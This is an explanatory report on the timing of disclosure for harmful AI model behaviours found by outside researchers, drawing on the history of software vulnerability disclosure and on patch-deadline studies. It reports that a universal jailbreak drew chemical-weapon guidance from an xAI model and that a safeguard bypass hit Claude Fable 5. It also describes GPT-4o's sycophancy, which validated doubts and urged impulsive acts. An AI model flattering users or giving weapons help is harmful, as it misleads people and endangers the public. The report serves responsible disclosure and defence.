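# When to publish harmful AI model behaviors found by outside researchers

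## Model flaws, the people who find them and the three choices of timing

Flaw disclosure means telling others about a defect in a computer system so that someone can repair it or guard against it. Software makers and security researchers have argued about how to do this since the early 1990s and have settled on some customs, but the customs for AI models are still forming. When a researcher outside an AI company finds that its model behaves harmfully, they can publish at once, tell the company first and publish later, or stay silent. People disagree about these choices largely because they disagree about what private notice does. It may get a flaw fixed before anyone abuses it, or it may just keep users from hearing about a problem that the company is in no hurry to solve.

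Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, faced this choice in October 2025 after finding a way to make a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, answer a wide range of dangerous requests, including one for step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reports of security holes, excludes problems of this kind and directs them to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and attached screenshots. The only reply was automated, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Publishing the method might have forced xAI to act, but it would also have given the method to anyone who wanted such a weapon. Waiting made sense only if someone at xAI was working on a fix, and Barton-Cooper had no way to know whether anyone was.

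The previous April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Nobody needed a trick to trigger this behavior, and an attacker would have learned very little from a public warning.

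### What counts as a flaw

"Flaw" is the broadest term in use. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI needed a reporting process that covered more than security vulnerabilities, and later work adopted their term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared form for reporting AI problems, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be explicit or implicit, so a behavior can be a flaw even if the developer (the company that builds the model) never wrote a rule against it. In GPT-4o's case, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, did have a rule discouraging sycophancy.

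A flaw can exist before it hurts anyone. Longpre and colleagues use "incident" for cases where harm has occurred. They define "hazard" and "vulnerability" in identical words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and note that safety engineers use the first term and security professionals the second. That definition is too loose for decisions about timing, which depend a good deal on whether an attacker is involved. Here, a security vulnerability is more narrowly a flaw that does harm when an attacker exploits it, while a behavioral flaw harms people in ordinary use, with no attacker present. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, but also asks whether a specific technical fix exists before it calls something a security vulnerability.

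A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates jailbreaks into three types by how much they unlock. Minor jailbreaks get the model to do something probably harmless that the safeguards block as a precaution. Narrow ones unlock a specific harmful behavior, and universal ones, such as Barton-Cooper's, unlock a whole class of harmful behaviors.

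Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The time in between is the embargo, when only the finder, the developer and the people they choose to tell know of the flaw. Unlike an embargo, a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that binds the finder to secrecy, may have no end date.

### Who the outside finders are

Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort evaluators by their independence. First-party evaluators are the developer's staff, second-party evaluators work under contract to the developer, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it. Most academics and many nonprofit evaluators are third-party evaluators, although the same organization can test one model under contract and another without. Journalists also investigate AI systems. Longpre and colleagues cite ProPublica's 2016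 *Machine Bias*, on software that courts used to assess defendants, as an example of outside testing and investigation bringing risks to light. Other companies sometimes find flaws too. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Many ordinary users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days of its release.

The people who find flaws differ widely in how much of a model they can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access is complete and includes the ability to train the model further. Evaluators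 also have little time. Anthropic gave Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, two established evaluators, less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Most outside researchers have only black-box access to a model, and even that access is often poor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the practical problems: strict limits on the number of queries, updates to the model in the middle of a test, and providers who switch to a weaker version under heavy load without telling anyone. Outside researchers can therefore often show that a model misbehaves, but seldom why. They will also have trouble telling later whether the developer removed the cause or only blocked the examples in the report.

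Developers tend to attach conditions when they give outside researchers privileged access to a model. Transluce warns that these may include an NDA that prevents it from following its own disclosure policy. So the people who know most about a flaw may be less free to publish it than a user with a few screenshots, who can post them immediately.

### How developers fix a model

When someone finds a hole in ordinary software, the vendor usually changes a few lines of code and releases a patch, which users then have to install. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, notes that the fix sometimes never reaches the user's device. Much of the software debate over timing is about the delay before fixes reach users, because attackers can keep using a published vulnerability as long as some machines remain unpatched.

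A hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, has no such lag. When the developer changes the service, every user gets the change, whether or not they have heard of the flaw. The developer can make the change in several ways, which differ in speed and in how thoroughly they fix the flaw.

The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, the instructions developers place before each conversation, which they can rewrite in minutes. OpenAI finished rolling out its GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25, 2025. By Sunday its staff had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to soften the behavior. On Monday they began a rollback, a return to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is the most thorough fix, but it works only when an earlier version doesn't have the flaw.

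Filters take longer to build. Many developers run smaller AI systems, called classifiers, alongside the main model to spot and block dangerous requests or answers. After Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on the model and Anthropic suspended access to it. A little over two weeks later, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The classifier is only a partial fix, because the 99% figure applies to that one technique and the model behind the filter can still do what it could before.

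Removing the cause means changing the model itself, and here the comparison with software is weakest. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on lighter methods, such as fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) and unlearning (training meant to erase particular knowledge), and finds them unreliable. Sometimes the model merely hides the vulnerability better. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), offer an explanation. Fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place underneath, and a little further training can bring them back. Zingg and colleagues conclude that only retraining from scratch gives certainty that a vulnerability is gone, but that is far too expensive to do after every report.

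People disagree about how much this matters for an embargo. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure program for jailbreaks by saying that fixing them takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two positions are partly about different problems, since a developer can often block a jailbreak in days or weeks but may need far longer to make the underlying model safe. A finder deciding how long to wait need only wait for the block, provided it holds against more than the prompts in the report.

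None of this works for a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. The developer can release a better version, but users may never hear of it, or may have altered their copy so that the update no longer works with it. The developer also can't enforce a filter on someone else's computer.

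Zingg and colleagues also argue that the incentive to install a fix differs between software and models. A person who installs a software patch protects their own machine, so each installation leaves attackers with one fewer target. But a jailbreak's victim may never have used the model. An attacker with an old copy has no reason to update it, and the victim is no safer if every law-abiding user updates theirs.

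### The three choices, and the old quarrel behind them

According to Schneier (2001) in *Crypto-Gram*, people who found a bug in the early years of computer networks told only the vendor. In 1988 the group now known as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University, became a clearinghouse for these reports. It verified them, alerted the vendors, and published the details once a fix was available. If a vendor made no fix, the public could wait indefinitely for the details.

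On November 5, 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability and discuss how to fix it. It had no moderator at first. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, the list appealed to people partly because CERT's advisories were vague and slow to arrive. The first message in the archive concerned one of these advisories, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked its author for giving the facts "without a bunch of legal noise".

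Bugtraq's subscribers were soon arguing about the list's purpose. In a message that April, Vixie (1994) defended CERT, saying it had done a good service if it could tell vendors about a bug before everybody knew. But he also wrote that attackers usually found a hole and used it widely long before any defender noticed. Another subscriber held that once many people are exploiting a bug, keeping it from the administrators of the affected machines is "seriously irresponsible, destructive behavior". Simmons (1994), quoting that message in a reply the same day, agreed, but added that CERT was still worth having because it served a different function from Bugtraq. Much of the later debate also depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw.

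The other argument for publishing was that it made vendors act. Goerzen and Coleman describe how hackers spent the late 1990s exposing holes in Microsoft's products, while the company at first denied that some of them were flaws. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority. The campaign deserves some of the credit, but a run of destructive computer worms in 2001 had also pushed Microsoft to act.

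Critics of full disclosure also cited those worms. Culp (2001), writing from Microsoft in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed the security community for publishing the blueprints that the worm writers had used. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes an anti-disclosure movement that went further and opposed releasing any unpublished vulnerability, so that unskilled attackers would have nothing to copy. Even Bugtraq's moderator, Levy (2001), called full disclosure "a necessary evil".

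By then CERT/CC had moved closer to its critics' position. That October it adopted a policy of normally publishing every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It still refused to distribute working attack code, because in its experience such code harmed many more people than it helped. Modern coordinated disclosure makes much the same compromise by combining the CERT tradition of private notice with a deadline that addresses the complaint made on Bugtraq.

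For AI models, the case for immediate disclosure is strongest when a flaw is already hurting people who could protect themselves if they knew about it. Someone who learned in April 2025 that ChatGPT was praising every idea could discount the praise that day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the rollback followed widespread public complaints. OpenAI was also watching its own internal signals at the time, so it is unclear how much the publicity mattered.

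The case for coordinated disclosure is strongest when the flaw is a dangerous jailbreak of a hosted model. Publishing first gives attackers a working method, and ordinary users can't use the information to protect themselves. If the developer fixes the flaw during the embargo, the fix reaches everyone at once, leaving no unpatched users for attackers to target after publication. In this respect, coordinated disclosure suits hosted models better than the software it was developed for. It does require a developer that responds to researchers' reports.

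The case for silence is strongest when no one can repair the flaw and it mostly benefits people who want to do harm. Transluce reserves the right to withhold details that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, especially where the model's weights are public and a patch is not feasible. But silence also keeps the flaw from people who might build defenses, and it does not stop an attacker from finding it independently. Few researchers who stay silent seem to have weighed these considerations. Longpre and Appel find that many never report the flaws they discover because they lack legal protection and infrastructure for passing on their findings.

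## Deciding what kind of flaw has been found

The best time to publish depends first on how the flaw does harm. Secrecy can hide a flaw from attackers, but it can also hide it from the people being harmed. A researcher who misjudges how a flaw does harm may publish a working attack or leave users exposed for months as a courtesy to the developer.

### How Transluce sorts flaws

Transluce calls a reproducible flaw a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions. First, the flaw must be clearly defined and widely considered undesirable. Second, malicious actors must be able to exploit it in a way that gives them meaningful help and could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term. Third, it must have a specific technical fix that is feasible to make.

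Traditional security holes generally pass this test. They threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that an outsider can read or tamper with its data, or knock it offline. Only a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards pass. Some of these bear directly on a high-priority danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, and others, such as universal jailbreaks, are broad enough to be used for those purposes. Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first, then waits no more than 60 days before telling the public.

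Most other problems with a model's behavior count as behavioral flaws. Transluce's examples include sycophancy, manipulation, hate speech, sexual grooming of minors, and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested). The category also includes less serious jailbreaks, so it is somewhat broader than harm in ordinary use.

For behavioral flaws, Transluce does not promise the developer any advance notice. It decides case by case, and three questions guide the decision:

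- Does a reasonable and specific fix exist, or is this an unsolved scientific problem?
- Is the developer likely to make the fix within a reasonable window?
- Does keeping the flaw private during that window help public safety or harm it? Publicity might, for instance, help consumers pick safer products without giving much to malicious actors.

Transluce does not rank these questions, but the one about secrecy seems to matter most. If secrecy protects nobody, even the prospect of a quick fix is a poor reason to delay publication, because the developer can start work the day the finding appears.

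### Five flaws put to the test

A universal jailbreak that gets weapons instructions out of a hosted model, like the one Barton-Cooper reported to xAI, is the easiest of the five. It meets all three of Transluce's conditions, so the finder should tell the developer first. But flaws often transfer between similar models, as Longpre and Appel point out, so a fix by one developer may not make publication safe.

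A leak of private data also looks like a security vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe a view based only on outcomes, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. Cattell and colleagues, however, list an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT among "systematic errors", next to an image classifier that mislabeled pictures, and not among security holes. The researchers who found the attack still followed the software custom, telling OpenAI privately and publishing after 90 days.

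Transluce's test is less helpful if the leak has already exposed someone, because that person might want to change a password or warn a bank right away. Transluce lists the harm done by secrecy as a factor only for behavioral flaws, although it says it goes to the developer first "particularly" where evidence suggests this will reduce harm.

Excessive flattery involves no attacker, so it is a behavioral flaw. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o, so the answers to the two questions about fixing supported private notice, while the answer to the question about secrecy supported publication. A finder who told OpenAI and the public at the same time would have lost very little. If a model's flattery is milder and every earlier version shares it, the developer may have no specific fix to offer, in which case the finder has no reason to delay publication.

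Sexual conversation with minors is harder to classify. Transluce treats grooming as a behavioral flaw, and a model can certainly cause this harm with no attacker present. But almost everyone agrees that the behavior is wrong, and adults might misuse prompts that reliably produce sexual content. The finder can therefore tell the public right away that a product does this to children, so that parents can act, and send the prompts only to the developer, since parents don't need them. Holding the evidence may also be legally risky, because child sexual abuse material can be illegal to possess or send whatever the sender's motive. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found that only one gave guidance on such material.

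The test works worst for a model whose weights anyone can download. If a universal jailbreak works on such a model, no one can fix the copies already in circulation, so the flaw fails the condition that a feasible fix exists. Read literally, the policy then puts a jailbreak that elicits help with weapons in the same category as flattery. Transluce avoids the worst result only through its separate exception for dangerous details. Private notice may still help, because the developer can change its next release and companies that host the model can filter their own copies. If the downloadable model's flaw is flattery, the finder should simply publish, since only the people running the copies can do anything about it.

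The trouble comes from defining the kind of flaw partly by whether it can be fixed. Whether a developer can fix a flaw determines whether the finder has a reason to wait, but not whether publication would help an attacker. These questions are clearer when asked separately. When a flaw has no fix, the finder should withhold the method, perhaps indefinitely, if the harm requires an attacker, but publish right away if the flaw hurts ordinary users. Transluce reaches much the same results, but only by adding an exception.

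### Why the rules of software security do not carry over whole

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, were among those who warned against borrowing disclosure rules from software. They were responding to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on that field. One of two master's students who rebuilt the model objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several.

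Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides had failed to ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. It can help both, and the balance varies from field to field. The gain to attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. Attackers gain most when they are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The gain to defenders depends on whether they already knew about the finding, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

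Ordinary software does well by these measures. Vendors can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the problem, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the bug on their own, so keeping it secret gives less protection. Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted software bugs with a flaw in physical locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. They expected AI misuse to be more like the lock flaw, because it often exploits social habits. Criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, exploited people's trust in a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often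 than in computer security.

That conclusion is about research that helps people misuse AI against society, and it does not directly apply to a defect in one company's model. A developer can change a hosted model centrally, which Shevlane and Dafoe count in favor of disclosure. But a jailbreak is easier to exploit than most software bugs, because a published prompt may contain everything an attacker needs, and using it can take no more skill than copying and pasting. Both points favor a short embargo.

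Shevlane and Dafoe say little about harm that a model causes without an attacker. In an appendix, they suggest that researchers could delay publishing a text generator prone to profanity until someone fixes the problem. That makes sense when the delay keeps the generator out of use, but when the public is already using a model, delaying a warning about its flaw lets the harm continue.

Cattell and colleagues start from harms such as a model treating one group of people worse than another. They quote the definition of a vulnerability used by MITRE, which manages the main public catalog of software vulnerabilities. That definition requires a weakness that someone can exploit, damaging the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. A model with this flaw may have no such weakness, so the process for handling software vulnerabilities doesn't cover it.

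They also argue that behavioral flaws require a different kind of evidence. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so a vendor learns almost nothing from a single email that gets past its spam filter. Even thousands may not matter much, but a repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are unacceptable even once. Most behavioral flaws fall somewhere in between, and a finder who picked out the worst conversations may not have shown how the model usually behaves. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that a report state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

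The kind of flaw affects how soon it should be published. One working example can prove that a jailbreak exists, but a claim that a model flatters people too much, or is biased against some of them, needs a fair sample first. Immediate disclosure of a behavioral flaw should therefore mean publishing as soon as the measurement is sound, which may take longer than collecting a few screenshots.

Cattell and colleagues propose a reporting process based on the model card, a document in which the developer describes the model's purpose and limits. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside that stated intent and scope. The finder sends the developer sample inputs and outputs, and the developer can reject the report as technically unsound, out of scope or statistically weak. When a software vendor rejects a report, the finder can do little except go public. Under this proposal, the finder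 could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data before ruling. If many people start using the model for something the card doesn't cover, the panel could bring that use into scope.

*Building Trust*, a similar proposal from later in 2024, calls for a neutral body to number each confirmed safety problem, as MITRE's catalog does for software. The finder would first work through the problem with the model's provider. Either system would make it harder for a developer to dismiss a sound report. But both routinely send the finder to the developer first, even when a flaw is already hurting users. Transluce's case-by-case approach suits those flaws better, although it leaves a lot to the finder's judgment.

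### Whether jailbreaks can be fixed

Transluce treats a universal jailbreak as a flaw that can feasibly be fixed. Its view is closer to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's than to Google's. Barton-Cooper and Gleave hold that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, while Google regards fixing jailbreaks as long-term work.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested methods of this sort in *Rapid Response*. They took six known jailbreak strategies and gave a defense as few as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variations on each strategy, which the researchers used to train a classifier that screens users' prompts. Averaged across three models, including GPT-4o, the classifier cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6%, and of altered versions of the strategies that were not used in training by 93.6%. It only slightly increased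 refusals of harmless requests.

These are good results, but they come from a benchmark. The researchers made the altered attacks themselves in advance, whereas a real attacker would probe the new filter and adapt to it. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognize a successful jailbreak after the fact. They acknowledge that other leading defenses were broken within hours of release.

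Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 is better evidence that this works in practice. Still, nobody has managed to end jailbreaks altogether. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it examined, even though universal jailbreaks had become harder to find. Google is therefore right about the general problem, but not about the individual report.

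Google has also argued that jailbreaks do not belong in a bounty program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that such a program is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The reasoning is clearer in an earlier table of what the program covered, where Google (2023) separated problems by whether they harmed other users of its products. It put jailbreaks and hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) in a single entry for bad content that people generate "in your own session", but accepted reports of attacks that altered another user's account.

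That line makes sense for a company protecting its customers, but it is a bad guide to timing. A weapons jailbreak can harm people who have never used the product. A hallucination needs no attacker, and the public is better off knowing about it. Grouping the two hides whether a flaw needs an attacker, which should decide when to publish. British officials see more of a parallel with software. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute think bounty programs for safeguard bypasses could help, as vulnerability disclosure does for ordinary software.

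### How misclassification shows

A developer that calls a fixable flaw inherent to the technology gives itself a reason not to fix it and the finder a reason to stop waiting. One warning sign is that the finder reported a single method and the developer responded about the whole category. For example, saying that jailbreaks are an open research problem doesn't explain why the developer can't block this one, even though the statement is true. The finder can also check how other developers handled similar flaws. After Fable 5, a company that says a similar bypass will take years to fix should be able to explain how its case differs.

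The reporting channel can also make a flaw look less fixable than it is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product and could flag a bad response but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it. A developer that sees only individual responses may block those, see the problem return, and conclude that it can't be fixed.

Developers have a motive to lean this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to advertise how well their models resist attack, and that they grade the severity of reports themselves, so a flaw one developer puts in its top category may barely interest another. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, and Gleave says that even these developers, though they listen, dispute how serious its findings are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both report jailbreaks and want better treatment for people who do.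 Their account shows that disputes happen, but not how often the developer is wrong.

Flaws can be misclassified in either direction. A developer might describe a behavioral flaw as a security matter and ask for an embargo, which would keep the warning from the users who need it. A finder might also wait for a fix to a problem that no one knows how to solve. Conversely, some finders treat a dangerous jailbreak as just another example of bad behavior and post it. Longpre and colleagues say that many jailbreaks end up on social media, "sometimes irresponsibly", and partly blame confusing reporting channels.

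A developer that treats "content" problems as less serious than technical flaws is also likely to overlook much of the harm that people notice. Piao and colleagues compared AI companies' disclosure policies with 320 reported incidents involving those companies' systems. The policies mostly dealt with technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned the safety of what the systems produced. The incidents came from a public database that depends on submissions from journalists, researchers and users, so it probably misses unpublicized security breaches.

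When the classification is in dispute, the finder can ask the developer what specific change it plans to make and when. If the developer has no answer and the flaw is hurting people in ordinary use, the finder has little reason to keep waiting. If the flaw is a dangerous jailbreak, the method is still unsafe to publish even without an answer, though the finder may be able to reveal that the flaw exists.

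## Judging whether a publication deadline speeds the fix

A finder who tells the developer first usually sets a deadline, expecting the company to fix the flaw sooner if it knows the public will hear about it. The evidence that deadlines have this effect comes from ordinary software, and nearly all of it is observational. Researchers compared the dates when flaws became public with the dates when vendors released patches, but they did not control either date.

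Publication can make a vendor hurry to fix a flaw because customers and attackers now know about it. The threat of publication can also make the vendor hurry while the flaw is still secret. A finder who sets a deadline relies on this threat, but the best-known study measured what vendors did after publication.

### How publication changed patching

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) covers 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. Because one vulnerability often affects several vendors, the study counted each vendor's response separately, for a total of 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs. The records came from CERT/CC, which normally told vendors before the public, and from SecurityFocus, which hosted the public mailing list Bugtraq. Some vendors had therefore learned of a flaw privately, and others at the same time as the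 public.

They used a hazard model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. It estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day, provided it hasn't already done so. In its usual form the model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βD + γX)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance of a patch at time t after the vendor learns of the flaw. D is 0 while the flaw is secret and 1 once it is public, and X stands for other factors, such as the flaw's severity. Publication multiplies the daily chance of a patch by exp(β). Since D can change partway through, one vendor can supply evidence about both secrecy and publication. The method also uses vendors that still had no patch when the study ended. A simple average of patch times would leave them out and make vendors look faster than they were.

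Arora and colleagues found that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch by nearly two and a half. Suppose a vendor has a 0.5% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw is secret. Half of such vendors would release one by day 139. If publication raises the daily chance to 1.2%, half would release one by day 58. In the real data, instant disclosure brought patches forward by about 35 days.

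An earlier version of the paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), reported almost the same multiplier but estimated that instant disclosure brings patches 29 days sooner. The finding that publication speeds up patches is therefore more consistent than any estimate of the days saved.

Publicity was one of several things that mattered. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others. Vendors also responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC handled. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis of flaws. If so, some of the speed came from who delivered the report and how good the report was.

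### Whether publication was the cause

The result is hard to interpret because finders didn't choose at random which flaws to publish. A finder may publish because attackers are already using a flaw, and the attacks alone might have made the vendor hurry. Another may hear that a patch is almost ready and publish a few days before it. In both cases, the patch could follow soon after publication even if publication didn't speed it up.

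Other pressures can also distort the comparison. Using a similar method, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. If publicity and political attention arrive together, a study that records only the publicity will overstate publicity's effect.

The bias can also run the other way. Finders may report the most dangerous flaws to vendors privately, and vendors may fix those first because they are dangerous. Private notice would then seem to speed fixes more than it does. The 2016 Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* shows a pattern like this in data released by Arora and colleagues. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than flaws that only the vendor knew about. The data came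 from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003, and were probably the second data set that the team used to check its results.

The blog suggests that vendors dealt with the most serious flaws first, and that these tended to be reported privately. That is plausible, but it means that any benefit of publication appears in these data only after adjusting for severity and other factors. The blog's own adjustment doesn't settle the question. It concludes that private disclosure lengthens the wait for a patch. But the average effect it calculates for private disclosure is positive, which in a hazard model of patching means a faster patch, so either the variable is mislabeled or the result is misinterpreted.

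The records are also probably missing flaws that finders reported privately and gave up on when the vendor ignored them, since these would never have entered a public database. These cases are the worst failures of private notice, so the study may understate how much publicity helps.

For a finder setting a deadline, the study's biggest limitation is that it has no clean group of vendors under no threat of publication. CERT/CC's 45-day rule was in force for most of the period, so many vendors in the "secret" condition already had a deadline. The study can show that actual publication added to whatever pressure they already felt, but not how they would have behaved without a deadline.

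### Why vendors might respond to a threat

Vendors have a financial reason to want a patch ready before publication. In *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, Telang and Wattal (2005) collected 146 vulnerability announcements, made between January 1999 and May 2004, about the products of 18 listed companies. They used an event study, comparing each share's return on the day of an announcement with the return expected from how the share had moved with the Nasdaq over 160 earlier trading days.

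On the day a flaw was announced, vendors lost an average of 0.63% of their market value, or about $860 million. When the vendor had no patch to offer, the loss was about 0.8 percentage points larger, after allowing for the severity of the flaw and several other factors. More severe flaws also cost vendors more. It made no clear difference whether the vendor or an outsider had found the flaw.

The losses may have been brief, since Telang and Wattal could not distinguish them from ordinary share price movements over periods of three days or more. Microsoft also accounted for more than 40% of the sample. The study is better evidence that investors noticed these announcements than that vendors suffered lasting damage.

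Telang and Wattal also suggest that a vendor may do better to keep quiet about a flaw, include the fix in a larger update, and announce the flaw only if someone else has already disclosed it. A vendor that expects to lose money from publication has a reason to persuade the finder not to set a deadline, as well as a reason to meet one.

Some evidence about the threat of disclosure itself comes from flaws that several vendors share. One vendor's patch may reveal the flaw to everyone, so the others risk exposure on a date they don't control. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, a 2006 conference paper, called this the "disclosure threat effect". The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), found that patching times responded both to rivals with the same flaw and to affected companies in other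 markets.

The companies in other markets are more interesting because they don't compete for the vendor's customers, so the risk of exposure explains their influence much better than ordinary competition does. The number of vendors sharing a flaw also depends very little on the finder's decisions, which avoids part of the selection problem. But the risk of exposure has no fixed date, and a vendor may treat it differently from a letter with a deadline.

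### What happened when Project Zero set deadlines

Google's Project Zero has more direct experience of deadlines. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had spent over a decade reporting flaws privately and letting vendors choose the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The team then gave vendors 90 days. By July 2025 it had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under this deadline and disclosed only 95 of them without a patch available to users. One vendor had become 40% faster at fixing flaws in the same product over seven years, and another had doubled the frequency of its security updates.

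Google Project Zero credits the deadline for the change from earlier practice, and a change that large is hard to dismiss. But the team is judging its own policy without a comparison group, and vendors may have been improving anyway. Schoen (2022), also of Project Zero, found that the average time to fix fell from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021, although the deadline stayed at 90 days. Schoen suspects that vendors had become used to disclosure policies and were learning from one another.

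Fix times also varied by vendor under the same deadline, averaging 25 days for Linux and 83 for Microsoft. Schoen attributes Microsoft's slower pace partly to its monthly update schedule. A deadline can influence when engineers start work, but the vendor's release schedule also affects when the patch comes out.

Part of the gain may have come from vendors delaying work on other finders' reports. Google Project Zero understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of those with no deadline. A single finder may therefore get a faster fix by setting a deadline, but if every finder did so, the advantage would shrink unless vendors assigned more people to the work. Google Project Zero hopes vendors would respond to more deadlines by investing more and ranking flaws by impact.

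Less prominent finders may not get the same response from vendors as Project Zero. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports because they trust the team and know it will publish. The team had extended only 10 deadlines in 2,103 cases. A vendor has less reason to believe that an unknown finder setting the same deadline for the first time will publish.

### What the 2026 records add

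Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined a decade of public records to see whether AI systems that find software vulnerabilities had changed how quickly vendors fix them. To measure fix times, they used advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-reporting program run by the security company Trend Micro. The program gives vendors 120 days to fix a vulnerability before publishing it. They sampled 1,417 of the 14,738 advisories it had published since 2016. The sample covered every quarter and included no advisory that credited an AI system.

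The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These figures cover only flaws that vendors fixed, so they leave out the reports that went worst. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but it covers only 28 fixed cases and may not mean much.

A median fix time just inside the deadline can mean that the deadline sped up fixes or that vendors put off the work until the deadline was near. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 110, shortly before the deadline. If the patch would have taken 200 days without a deadline, the deadline got it to users three months sooner. But if the work took only 20 days and the vendor put it off, a 60-day deadline would have got it to users much sooner. The advisory would list the same dates in both cases.

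The same deadline may speed up the slowest fixes while making vendors feel free to put off the easy ones. Long waits are not inevitable. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome fixed outside reports in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, and in 36 to 45 days in 2026. But Chrome is one well-funded product with frequent releases, so other vendors might not be able to match its speed.

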